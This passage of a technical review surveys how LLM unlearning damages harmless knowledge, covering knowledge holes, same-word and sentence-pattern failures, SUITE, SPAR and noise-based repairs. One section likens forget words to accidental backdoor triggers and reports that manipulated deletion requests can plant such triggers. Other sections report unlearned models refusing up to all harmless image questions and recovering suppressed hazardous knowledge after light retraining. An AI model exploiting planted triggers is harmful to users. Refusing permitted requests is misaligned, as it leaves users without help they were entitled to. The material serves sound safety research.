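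The correct answers to the generated questions are also unevenly distributed, with C correct 44% of the time and A only 10%. A model could therefore score 44% on RippleBench by always choosing C, compared with about 25% on a balanced test. This imbalance can affect before-and-after comparisons if unlearning makes a model favor one letter when it guesses, although Rinberg and colleagues argue that it cannot, since both models answer the same questions.

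Che and colleagues trained on biology papers, not on the WMDP questions, so the methods did not simply suppress the wording of the test. The forgetting carried over from one kind of text to another. Their retain set was Wikipedia text, and RippleBench takes its questions from Wikipedia. It's plausible that the models lost access to knowledge framed as it is in specialist papers but kept more of what they could recall when asked encyclopedia-style questions. That would still be narrow forgetting, though a different kind from the one Rinberg and colleagues describe.

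### Why neighbouring facts suffer

The gradient product that Wang and colleagues used to track damage during training also applies to single facts. If the gradients of two facts point in similar directions, a gradient ascent step that removes one also damages the other.

Facts of the same form can have very similar gradients. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it disrupts the Paris fact itself. The figure measures how closely the two facts' updates align, not how often the model gets Madrid wrong. The paper's explanation is that most of the activations involved are shared by many facts, so the update changes whatever depends on them.

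In linear regression, where the model predicts θ·x, the effect can be written exactly. Gradient ascent on a deleted example x_f moves θ along x_f, which shifts the prediction for a retained example x_q in proportion to the overlap ⟨x_q, x_f⟩. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows that the extra squared error, compared with retraining, grows to leading order with the square of that overlap.

A cleverer update can avoid some of this damage, but only up to a point. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) writes down what a harmless update Δw would have to satisfy:

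$$g_f\cdot\Delta w\ge Q,\qquad g_r\cdot\Delta w\le 0,\qquad \lVert\Delta w\rVert\le R$$

The gradients of the loss on the forget and retain sets are g_f and g_r. An unlearning update must raise the forget loss by at least Q, must not raise the retain loss, and must be no longer than R. If the gradients meet at an acute angle φ, the update can raise the forget loss by at most R‖g_f‖ sin φ. If the developer requires more than that in one step, the retain loss must rise. As the two sets become more alike, φ shrinks towards zero, and so does the amount of forgetting possible without raising the retain loss. The condition covers only the average retain loss, so the loss on an individual example close to the forgotten topic may rise before this limit is reached.

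### Well-connected facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied how a fact's connections affect whether it survives unlearning. They built two graphs linking entities that appear together, one of characters, places and objects in the Harry Potter novels and one of entities in Wikipedia articles on United States senators from 2000 to 2010. They asked four models with between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters 1,200 questions per subject. They gave each question an entanglement score by adding up the entities it names, with less weight for those further from the central figures.

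Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations between connectedness and recall of +0.39 to +0.51. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a KL term, the correlation was negative in all eight pairings of subject and model, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25. Retraining the model on generic answers weakened the correlation but left it positive.

Shah and colleagues infer that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so GA updates those parameters repeatedly. A method that only hid the answers would have moved the correlation towards zero, not below it. The explanation is reasonable, but a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall, and Shah and colleagues did not trace the shared parameters directly.

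The researchers tried to test causation by rewriting questions to name more or fewer connected entities. Under GA with KL, raising the score of low-scoring questions cut recall from 13% to 4%, and lowering the score of high-scoring ones increased recall from 37% to 62%. Both changes go in the predicted direction, but the high-scoring questions began with much better recall than the low-scoring ones, which is the reverse of what the negative correlation implies. The rewrites also changed more than the score, because naming a specific bill or character gives the model different clues.

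All of these questions concerned the subject that Shah and colleagues were trying to remove, so applying the result to harmless related facts is an inference. If a fact outside the forget set relies on the same heavily used parameters, it should take the same repeated damage, but the KL term may give it protection that the target doesn't get.

### Personal records that fade together

Damage can also spread between records that have no obvious connection in meaning. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on personal details, such as email addresses, from the published emails of the energy company Enron. The model could then give 14.5% of the details when asked directly. They used 20% of the records as the forget set and checked what happened to the rest.

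Gradient ascent (GA) cut recall to 0.49% on the forget set and to 0.43% on records it was not applied to. The MMLU score stayed at its original 52.59%, so the standard check did not reveal this loss, which is similar to the knowledge holes that Ko and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues partly welcomed the result because they wanted to remove all the private data. For a company that has to delete one customer's details and keep everyone else's, it would be over-forgetting, since a model retrained without that customer's details would still recall the others.

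The gradient product between a record and the forget set correlated strongly with how much the model forgot, at 0.73 under GA and 0.55 under NPO. The correlation reached only 0.36 for similarity between the model's activations, and it was almost zero (−0.05) for a person's position in the network of senders and recipients. These results directly support the gradient account and suggest that distance in meaning predicts damage only where related topics also have similar gradients. Two colleagues' email addresses, for example, need not have more similar gradients than two strangers' addresses.

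Chen and colleagues asked for every Enron record with the same template, "Tell me the" followed by the type of detail and the person's name. GA may therefore have taught the model to stop answering that kind of question. The records were mostly still in the model. After further training on 50 examples, recall rose to about 54% on the forget set and 55% on the rest, not far below the 61% the original model reached after similar training.

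### Which neighbours have to go

Some loss of related knowledge is unavoidable if a model must not be able to deduce the fact it was made to forget. Suppose a model must forget that Ann is Ben's grandmother, but retains the facts that Ann is Carl's mother and that Carl is Ben's father. It can deduce the forgotten fact from the other two. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls forgetting deep only if the remaining facts no longer allow such a deduction, and prefers a solution that keeps as many other facts as possible. In this case, the model must also forget one of the two remaining facts, whichever unlearning method is used. The retraining standard is less demanding here, because a retrained model could also make the deduction if both facts appear in documents the developer may keep.

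The same problem occurs on a larger scale with hazardous knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues point out that removing a concept may require removing its building blocks, which harmless concepts also depend on. To stop a model from working out how to modify a virus, a developer may also have to remove its knowledge of some ordinary laboratory techniques.

Losing knowledge is not justified when its only link to the forgotten topic is that the two appear together in text. Papers on influenza often mention herd immunity, but knowing how herd immunity works does not give anyone a way to build a weapon. Similarly, nobody can work out the capital of France from the capital of Spain. A better unlearning method could in principle preserve what the model knows about herd immunity and the capital of Spain.

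RippleBench ranks articles by their similarity to the target, so it cannot separate the target's building blocks from harmless related topics, which can be equally similar. A loss at rank 20 may be an unavoidable result of removing the hazard, but a loss on lists of films is plainly a fault.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that performance degrades more on retain examples whose representations are closer to the forget set, and proposes sampling those examples more often during unlearning. This should help preserve harmless related knowledge, but Li and colleagues found that training on text close to the target can also restore the hazardous knowledge. Developers who want to protect related knowledge therefore first have to decide which of it could help the model recover what was removed.

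## Knowledge holes that standard benchmarks miss

RippleBench can detect damage only on topics in its Wikipedia ranking. Ko and colleagues instead search for questions that a particular unlearned model fails. Under their rule for unintended loss, a question is a knowledge hole if it is valid and well formed, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the answer. Requiring validity excludes nonsense prompts, which any model could answer badly.

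### How the search works

The search begins close to the forget set. A language model picks a few key terms from each forget example and writes a harmless general question about each term. For example, it might take the term "potassium nitrate" from instructions for a pipe bomb and write a question about how farmers use it. Ko and colleagues call the knowledge that these questions test *adjacent*. The model that writes the questions has no access to the unlearned model, so it cannot select questions that the unlearned model fails.

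To find failures further away, Ko and colleagues train another model, based on Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. The question writer proposes a question *q*, the unlearned model gives a response *r*, and a judge model, GPT-4o mini, scores the pair:

$$J(q,r)=\mathbb{1}_{q\ \text{valid}}\times\big(10\cdot\mathbb{1}_{r\ \text{gibberish}}+(1-\mathbb{1}_{r\ \text{gibberish}})\,c(q,r)\big)$$

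The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition below it holds and 0 otherwise. The number c(q, r) runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse answers. A valid question therefore gets a reward of 10 if the answer is gibberish and a small reward if the answer is good, while an invalid question gets nothing. The full reward also has terms that favour questions unlike the earlier ones in wording and meaning, because otherwise the question writer could find a single failure and repeat it.

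Training starts from a mixture of adjacent questions and questions based on the retain set, which helps the search cover more varied topics. Ko and colleagues keep the questions that earned the maximum score of 10 during training, and call the knowledge these questions test *latent*.

GPT-4o mini then removes invalid questions and any question that an example in the forget set helps to answer. For the latent questions, a program also removes near-duplicates and picks a subset about as diverse as the adjacent questions. Ko and colleagues score the original model only afterwards, on the final questions, so its answers affect neither the reward nor this filtering.

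### What Ko and colleagues found

Ko and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to Mistral-7B-Instruct. GAKL is gradient ascent with a KL term, and NPOGD is NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. LLMU combines gradient ascent and retain training with a term that trains the model to answer harmful prompts with irrelevant text. The forget set was 50 harmful examples on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons, taken from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of dangerous requests and answers. The retain set was the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They trained each model until it gave no harmful answers to the forget prompts.

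For the fourth method, RMU, they used the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released. They wrote the adjacent questions for RMU from 200 texts in the WMDP biology corpus.

A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the mean scores before and after unlearning, and the share of answers that scored 1 afterwards.

| Method | Adjacent, mean | Adjacent, scoring 1 | Latent, mean | Latent, scoring 1 | MMLU | MT-Bench |
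|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.9 → 1.1 | 89.4% | 0.535 → 0.512 | 6.7 → 5.1 |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1 → 1.1 | 89.4% | 0.535 → 0.516 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.2 → 1.2 | 82.3% | 0.535 → 0.536 | 6.7 → 6.0 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 98.7% | 0.585 → 0.574 | 7.3 → 7.0 |

MMLU hardly changed for any of the four. MT-Bench, which asks for written answers, did fall clearly for LLMU and GAKL, so the standard tests did not miss everything. RMU shows the widest gap between the two kinds of test. It lost about one point in a hundred on MMLU and 0.3 points on MT-Bench, yet nearly half of its answers to adjacent questions got the lowest possible score. (TruthfulQA scores even rose for the three Mistral models, which had trained on its questions.)

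All three Mistral models failed the question "What's the best way to lose weight". The LLMU model output "Ah, the smell of freedom is so sweet, like sugarcane in Cuba". The GAKL model's answer began sensibly but then repeated the word "here", and the NPOGD model started a sentence and then repeated the numeral 1.

The judge's detailed ratings show the same difference. On latent questions, the judge gave LLMU's answers an average of 2.7 out of 5 for fluency but only 1.1 for relevance, and gave GAKL's about 1 on both. LLMU had trained the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, and the model evidently began to answer harmless ones the same way.

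These failures appeared with different judges and different ways of updating the model. In the main experiments, Ko and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices. They also repeated LLMU with updates to all the parameters, using three random seeds and three judge models. Depending on the judge, 21% to 24% of adjacent answers and 58% to 61% of latent answers scored 1. MT-Bench averaged 6.6, almost the same as before unlearning. The mean adjacent score was about 5.2 with a standard deviation of about 2, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of the damage.

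### What the 98.7% measures

The 98.7% failure rate for RMU is 74 questions out of 75. The search collected 1,627 questions, filtering for validity and overlap left 359, and selecting for diversity left 75. All 75 had earned the top reward because the unlearned model answered them with gibberish, so a very high failure rate is built into the procedure. The result shows that holes exist and that an automated search can find them, but not how often an ordinary user would run into one.

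Results from earlier in LLMU's training show how little the latent score depends on the amount of damage:

| Training step | Harmful prompts answered | Adjacent, mean | Adjacent, scoring 1 | Latent, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.7 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.0 | 0.6% | 1.3 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.4 | 38.5% | 1.1 |

At step 600, the model still answered almost all the adjacent questions adequately, but the latent set found by the search had a mean score of 1.3. A similar search would probably also find some bad answers from a seven-billion-parameter model that had not undergone unlearning, but Ko and colleagues do not report running one on the original Mistral or Zephyr.

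The original models' scores on the latent questions are only a partial substitute for that control, because Ko and colleagues selected the questions for the unlearned model's failures and not for the original's. Some of the gap must come from this one-sided selection. The selection can't account for most of RMU's gap, because the original Zephyr averaged 7.7 and never scored 1. The Mistral holes are less clear-cut because the original Mistral averaged only about 6 on them. Some of its answers were probably mediocre and may not meet the condition that the original answers well.

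"Latent" is also a misleading label for RMU's 75 questions. They mostly concern viruses, vaccines, diagnostics and epidemiology, which are close to the forgotten subject, so they are not evidence that RMU damaged unrelated topics. For the Mistral models, the search did reach topics far from drugs and weapons, including cooking, folklore and entertainment.

Some of RMU's failures may not be knowledge holes. Li and colleagues had trained the released model on the biology corpus, and Ko and colleagues drew their 200 texts from it. If the filter compared questions only with those 200 texts, it would have let through questions answered elsewhere in the corpus. One failure concerns the limitations of the World Health Organization's influenza surveillance, which an epidemiology paper might well discuss.

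The adjacent figures come closer to measuring prevalence, since nobody picked the questions for having failed. They suggest that between about a third and three quarters of simple questions about terms in the forget set drew an extremely poor answer. The samples are small, with 161 questions for Mistral and 105 for Zephyr, so RMU's 45.7% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The figures also apply only to questions about those terms. Someone who asks the model mainly about cooking or film would probably meet fewer failures, but these data don't measure how many fewer.

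Even among adjacent prompts, the rate depends heavily on when training stops. Between steps 600 and 740, LLMU's harmful answers fell from two of the 50 prompts (4%) to none, while the share of adjacent answers scoring 1 rose from 0.6% to 38.5%. Most of the adjacent damage therefore came from eliminating the last two harmful answers. This fits SAUL's evidence that a stopping rule can prevent part of the harm, although stopping early here leaves a model that still answers two dangerous requests.

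### Two attempts at repair

Once developers know which questions the model can no longer answer, they can retrain it to answer them. Ko and colleagues tried this in two ways, both with LLMU.

In the simpler version, they trained the unlearned model further on the holes they had found. Ordinary training raised the mean adjacent score from 3.5 to 7.5, slightly above the original model's 7.3, and no adjacent answer still scored 1. It also raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 0.10. Training with a KL objective improved the adjacent answers almost as much but raised the rate of harmful answers to 0.90.

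The training questions had all passed as harmless, so they are unlikely to have taught the model how to make a weapon. LLMU had probably suppressed much of the harmful knowledge without erasing it, and the repair removed the suppression along with the damage. Similarly, a little training on 50 examples brought back most of the Enron records.

Ko and colleagues then ran a new search on each repaired model. Of the new latent questions, 65.5% drew an answer scoring 1 after ordinary training and 15.0% after KL training. The KL-trained model had recovered both its harmless and its harmful answers, so its result is the closest in the study to a search on an intact model. It shows that the search does not produce a failure rate near 90% on every model. But that model's mean score was still only 2.3, which is more evidence that a persistent search can make a fairly intact model score poorly.

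The other approach was to start again from the original model and put the holes in the retain set. After the first unlearning, Ko and colleagues replaced 700 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions with 600 latent and 100 adjacent ones, repeated the unlearning, and searched for new holes. They did this for three rounds, each time training until the rate of harmful answers reached zero.

| Round | Adjacent, scoring 1 | Latent, scoring 1 |
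|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

The latent column may overstate how badly the repair failed, because each round used new questions from a fresh search, and such a search tends to produce a high failure rate. A better test is the 600 latent questions that Ko and colleagues had added to the retain set for the first round. Before the repair, 538 of them drew an answer scoring below 2. Afterwards, 373 still did. The repair was therefore weak even on questions that the model had been trained to answer during unlearning.

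It's hard to infer a trend from the adjacent column. Ko and colleagues report only one result per round, and their trials with different seeds showed that such results can vary a lot. Each run also stops when the last harmful answers disappear, which is where adjacent answers deteriorated rapidly in the first experiment. The improvement in round 1 and the collapse in round 2 may both be partly luck. Either way, a developer using the method can't be sure that another round will improve the model.

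Ko and colleagues conclude that developers should predict which harmless knowledge is at risk and protect it before unlearning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers some support, finding that retain data marking the boundary of the target reduced collateral loss for most methods.

### Holes in models that process images

Models that take images as well as text can also lose harmless answers. In *SafeEraser*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) used dangerous questions about images as a forget set for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind. They then paired questions from the forget set with harmless pictures. With all four methods tested, the unlearned models refused between 98.6% and 100% of these pairs. Gradient ascent had produced no refusals on the harmful questions, so its 100% presumably includes gibberish. With refusal training, the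 smaller model refused every harmless pair, yet its average on standard image benchmarks fell only from 64.4 to 63.7.

The remedy adds harmless pairs of this type to the training data, with the original model's answers. This cut the refusal rate to between 27% and 32%, which is still very high for the type of input the remedy covers.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,128 forget examples from the SafeEraser collection and as many retain examples from a set of science questions. It defines a hole much as Ko and colleagues do, but adds that the harmless input should lie close to the forget set in the model's internal representations. It also counts an unnecessary refusal as a failure.

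To find such inputs, GPT-4o extracted general patterns from the harmful answers, such as a list of numbered steps or the phrase "fill A with B", and built harmless questions around them. One question asks for more ways to open a stubborn glass jar, after listing two the user has already considered. The test has 800 questions on subjects like home repairs and exam revision. You et al. did not choose the questions by failure rate, which avoids the selection problem in Ko's latent set. But the questions were designed to resemble the forgotten answers, so the scores measure performance on similar material, not in everyday use.

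The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MM-Vet and VizWiz are general tests of answering questions about images, and the last two columns come from the 800 harmless questions. SPAR is the repair that You and colleagues propose.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | MM-Vet | VizWiz | Refusals | Mean score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 23.8 | 39.6 | 1.3% | 7.2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 60.3% | 24.2 | 42.7 | 0.8% | 2.9 |
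| NPO | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Refusal training | 5.4% | 23.4 | 29.1 | 32.5% | 4.0 |
| RMU | 0% | 25.3 | 31.7 | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| SPAR | 0% | 25.4 | 37.9 | 2.2% | 7.1 |

RMU is again the clearest case. It eliminated the harmful answers and slightly raised the MM-Vet score, but the score on the harmless questions fell by about four fifths. The results support a weaker claim than that of You et al., who call holes a systematic consequence of unlearning that standard utility tests cannot reveal. One standard test, VizWiz, did show some damage, with scores falling by a fifth under RMU and by a quarter under refusal training. NPO damaged the model so badly that any test would have caught it. Gradient ascent with KL barely reduced the harmful answers, so it is a poor example of the damage successful unlearning causes.

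The training settings may explain some of these results. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared RMU with gradient ascent plus KL on the same LLaVA model. RMU did clearly better at one learning rate and much worse at a rate five times higher. Even after tuning the settings for each of nine methods, they found none that removed real-world knowledge cleanly. Gradient difference had the best overall balance on LLaVA, but it cut multiple-choice accuracy from 72% to 48% on new images of people, landmarks and other things the model was supposed to remember.

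### Whether SPAR closes the holes

You et al. argue that RMU's loss penalizes everything in the activations on a harmful answer, including the grammar and layout that harmless answers share. Their method, SPAR, modifies RMU to try to exempt those shared parts. Its loss is the sum of three weighted terms, including a retain term (weight α) that works much as it does in RMU and an anchored forget loss (weight β) that applies RMU's forget loss to filtered activations. For each harmful answer, the filter finds the two strongest directions in the activations of a frozen reference model and subtracts much of what lies along them from the activations of the model in training. You et al. assume that these directions mostly carry sentence structure, so that the forgetting affects mainly the content. The reference model has to stay frozen. When they took the directions from the model in training instead,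 that model still answered 71% of harmful requests, possibly because it learned to move harmful content into the directions that the filter protects.

The remaining term, the abstracted enhancement loss, trains the model only on the connecting words of the same harmful answers, with the content words masked and the image left blank.

After unlearning with SPAR, LLaVA answered none of the harmful requests and scored 7.07 on the harmless questions, compared with 7.17 for the original model. This is good evidence that, in at least one case, a model can forget harmful answers without losing harmless ones of the same form, although Ko and colleagues had suggested that successful unlearning might make collateral forgetting inevitable.

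SPAR works only within a narrow range of settings. With α at 600 it gave the result above, but at 200 the score on harmless questions dropped to 3.2, and at 1,800 the model answered 67% of harmful requests. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 also undid the forgetting.

On another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the SPAR repair raised the share of harmful requests answered from 17% to 80%. You and colleagues attribute this to the model's smaller activation vectors, in which structure and content are harder to separate, and to its stronger safety training, which may have led the filter to treat refusals as part of the sentence structure. That could explain why the model forgot little, but not really why it answered so many more harmful requests. It may matter more that the enhancement loss trains the model on the wording of harmful answers while the filter weakens the forget loss that should counteract this. With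 the filter off, the model answered 19% of harmful requests, still no improvement on the original. RMU alone brought the rate to zero on Qwen, but with a mean score of 1.2 on the harmless questions. No method in the comparison both prevented harmful answers and preserved good answers to harmless questions on that model.

The 800 questions are also a weak test of SPAR because they check for damage to general patterns in the harmful answers, which are what SPAR protects. The models that Ko et al. repaired also did much better on the questions the repair had covered, but a new search then exposed further failures. You et al. report no such search for SPAR. Their result on LLaVA weakens the case that holes are unavoidable, but it does not yet give developers a dependable way to avoid them.

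Chew and colleagues offer a theoretical argument on the other side. They prove that removing knowledge from a model's original training must reduce its score on retained knowledge by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}>0$$

Here γ is how far the score on the target has to fall, and K is the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the parameters. The number ε₀ limits how much a small update could improve the retained knowledge, and μ sets how fast the penalty grows as the parameters move. The proof assumes that moving the parameters in any direction carries such a penalty. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the hope behind methods like SPAR is that moving in some directions does little harm. Chew and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong and describe the result as conditional.

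You and colleagues tested mainly for damage to patterns in text. They suggest that unlearning pictures of weapons might also impair recognition of tools or sports equipment, but leave this for later work. Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested image understanding in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, using 1,000 invented people with computer-generated faces. After unlearning, they asked the model about private details, such as salaries, and about things anyone could see in the picture. Refusal training and a method that prunes neurons both made the model forget the private details but also damaged its general image understanding. Zeng and colleagues reduced the damage by discarding parts of the forgetting update that conflicted with an update learned from a few retained examples.

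## Harmless questions that fail because of a word or a sentence pattern

An unlearned model can also fail a question on an unrelated subject because the question shares a word or a sentence pattern with the forget set. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after liftoff in 1986. Any change that makes the right answers less likely will lower the forget loss. If the name "Challenger" appears throughout the forget questions and nowhere in the retain set, a model that fails every question containing the name satisfies the training as well as one that has lost the facts. The model can also learn to fail on a pattern such as "How many seconds after". Only a retain set that contains harmless questions with the same words and patterns can rule this out.

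### SUITE's four kinds of retention question

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), a training set and test for this problem. It has four topics to forget: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, four kinds of question check what the model retains.

| Kind | How it relates to the forget set | Example for the Challenger topic |
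|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 16 tiers of topics, from close to distant | When did Space Shuttle Challenger first fly? |
| Same pattern | Same sentence form, unrelated subject | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m? |
| Same word | Same term, unrelated subject | How deep is Challenger Deep, in feet? |
| General knowledge | No relation | In what year did Julius Caesar's assassins kill him? |

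For this topic, tier 0 covers the shuttle itself, apart from the disaster. Tier 1 covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia, tier 10 the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and tier 15 the International Space Station. The test questions differ from the training questions, and tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test.

SUITE also tests whether a model has forgotten 25 facts per topic. It uses direct questions, indirect questions that don't name the topic, and reverse questions that give the fact and ask what it refers to. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of the question gets the model to reveal it.

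### What models lost without such training

Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on questions modelled on an older benchmark, LKF, with retain questions only from tiers 1 to 5. They then ran SUITE's test on the resulting models. Among the methods, PDU treats forgetting as a constraint, as SAUL does, and JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea". The figures are percentages of correct answers.

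| Method | General knowledge | Same pattern | Same word | Tier 0 | Tiers 6–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 | 48 |
| GradDiff | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 19 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 | 38 |
| PDU | 87 | 20 | 64 | 12 | 34 |
| JensUn | 88 | 24 | 64 | 0 | 43 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 | 45 |

GradDiff cut accuracy by five sixths on same-pattern questions, 40% on same-word questions and 60% on distant topics, so much of the damage is general and not a reaction to wording. NPO, PDU and JensUn give better evidence that sentence patterns matter, because they preserved general knowledge but cut accuracy on same-pattern questions by 10 to 16 points.

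RMU is the clearest case of failures caused by a word. It lost only two or three points on general knowledge, same-pattern questions and distant topics, but it lost 14 points on same-word questions and its entire score on tier 0, which asks about the shuttle called Challenger. The test has only 50 same-word questions and 25 tier 0 questions, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between RMU's losses on these questions and on the others is large.

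With RMU, forgetting also depended on the name. The model gave 4% of the facts in response to direct questions, which name the Challenger. Adding indirect questions raised this to 80%, and reverse questions, whose answer is the name, produced every fact. The model had lost harmless uses of the word "Challenger" but kept its knowledge of the disaster.

Peleg and colleagues also examined ten harmless questions containing the name "Challenger". One asks which letter in the word is the first to repeat. The RMU model responded to all ten with gibberish, repeating the word "Answer". When the researchers wrote "challenger" in lower case, which the model reads as different tokens, it gave plausible answers. It correctly named Dodge as the maker of the Challenger muscle car, a question the original model got wrong.

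The other methods failed differently. JensUn inserted "No" into six of the ten answers, sometimes repeating it until the answer ended, but into only two with the lower-case spelling. NPO seldom produced gibberish, but two of its answers mentioned the disaster when nobody had asked about it. GradDiff's answers were poor with either spelling, which again suggests general damage. PDU's answers were all fluent but not all correct.

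Besides SUITE, *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work in which unlearning did the most damage to questions similar in form to the forgotten ones. For example, making a model forget when the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born could damage its answer to when Donald Trump was born. Questions about different people can be more alike in form than questions about the same person. On TOFU, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that questions asking for forgotten authors' names have a structural similarity of 0.45 to name questions about other authors, but only 0.23 to other questions about the same authors. This makes the earlier finding about Paris and Madrid harder to interpret, because those two sentences share a pattern as well as a kind of fact.

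### Forget words as accidental triggers

In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples in a model's training data so that a chosen word later makes the model misbehave. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that unlearning does this by accident. Under RMU, a token that is common in the forget text and rare in the retain text becomes associated with the random vector c·u. When the token appears in a harmless prompt, its activations move towards that vector and disrupt the model's later computations.

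Dang and colleagues treat the disturbance as small random noise ε with variance η. To a first approximation, the model's output then shifts by

$$\Delta\approx J^{\top}\varepsilon,\qquad \Delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\ \eta\,J^{\top}J)$$

where J measures how strongly the output depends on the activations. If this is right, a stronger push during unlearning should do more harm to harmless prompts. When Dang and colleagues raised c in RMU, accuracy on prompts containing a forget word did tend to fall.

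They extend the account to NPO and its relatives, which directly raise the loss on forget text, by showing that random noise in the activations also raises that loss. But a method might raise the loss without scrambling the activations, so for these methods the experiments are more persuasive than the theory.

The main experiment takes MMLU questions and replaces one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. For example, a question about facial paralysis now has the virus as one of its four answers. The right answer stays in place, so the change should, if anything, make the question slightly easier. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, with the noise-based remedy (RNA) in the last column. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. MSE is a squared-error alternative to the KL retain term.

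| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with forget word | Same, with RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| NPO with KL | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| NPO with MSE | 26.2% | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| DPO with MSE | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

The original model gained a little from the absurd option. The unlearned models got much worse, and DPO with MSE fell to the level of guessing, although none had lost more than five percentage points on ordinary MMLU. Dang and colleagues report that, in relative terms, three RMU-type methods lost an average of 23% of the original model's accuracy, and six NPO- and DPO-type methods lost 43%. The researchers chose a word that is frequent in the forget set, so rarer forget words may do less harm.

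A malicious user can also exploit this weakness by submitting manipulated deletion requests that turn common words into triggers, as Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*.

### Adding noise to the retain targets

As a remedy, Dang and colleagues propose random noise augmentation (RNA), which changes the retain term. The training program runs the original model on retain text, adds a little random noise to its activations at one layer, and uses the result as the target for the model in training. They hope the noisy targets make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those from forget words. The method needs no extra passes through the model.

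RNA raised accuracy on the altered questions for all nine methods. On average, it recovered 66% of the lost accuracy for the RMU-type methods and 52% for the others, but the results varied widely. DPO with MSE regained nearly all of its lost accuracy, while NPO with MSE gained only three points. Ordinary techniques against overfitting were less reliable. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, seemed to restore the accuracy of NPO with MSE, but that model still scored 51.9% on WMDP, so very little had been unlearned.

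The theory behind RNA is weaker than these results. Dang and colleagues estimate the probability that a forget word no longer raises the loss after RNA as

$$P\approx\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g'\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

Here ν is the variance of the added noise, and g and g′ measure how sensitive the loss is to the activations without and with the forget word, respectively. If η equals ν and the two sensitivities are equal, P is about 0.35. More noise raises P, but never above 0.5. In the experiments, too much noise lowered accuracy.

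RMU's retain term is a squared distance, so adding noise to the target changes the term's average only by a constant. The noise therefore leaves the goal of the training unchanged, and any benefit must come from the randomness it adds to individual updates.

RNA also makes models less secure. When Dang and colleagues trained the models again on samples of the forget set, those with RNA recovered the hazardous knowledge faster than those without.

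### Training on the boundary

SUITE's training set includes harmless questions that contain the forget words and patterns. The table compares models trained on the older kind of data with models trained on SUITE for the Challenger topic. Retention is the average score over all retention questions, and the original model scores 51.1%.

| Method | Retention, older data | Retention, SUITE | Facts revealed, older data | Facts revealed, SUITE |
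|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 23.8% | 45.2% | 16% | 4% |
| PDU | 39.5% | 46.8% | 92% | 36% |
| JensUn | 45.7% | 49.1% | 12% | 0% |
| NPO | 40.8% | 39.8% | 96% | 12% |
| RMU | 46.9% | 49.8% | 100% | 100% |

GradDiff recovered most of its lost retention. NPO's retention did not improve, but NPO forgot far more than before, so the new questions may have prevented a further loss. RMU gained a little retention but still failed to forget.

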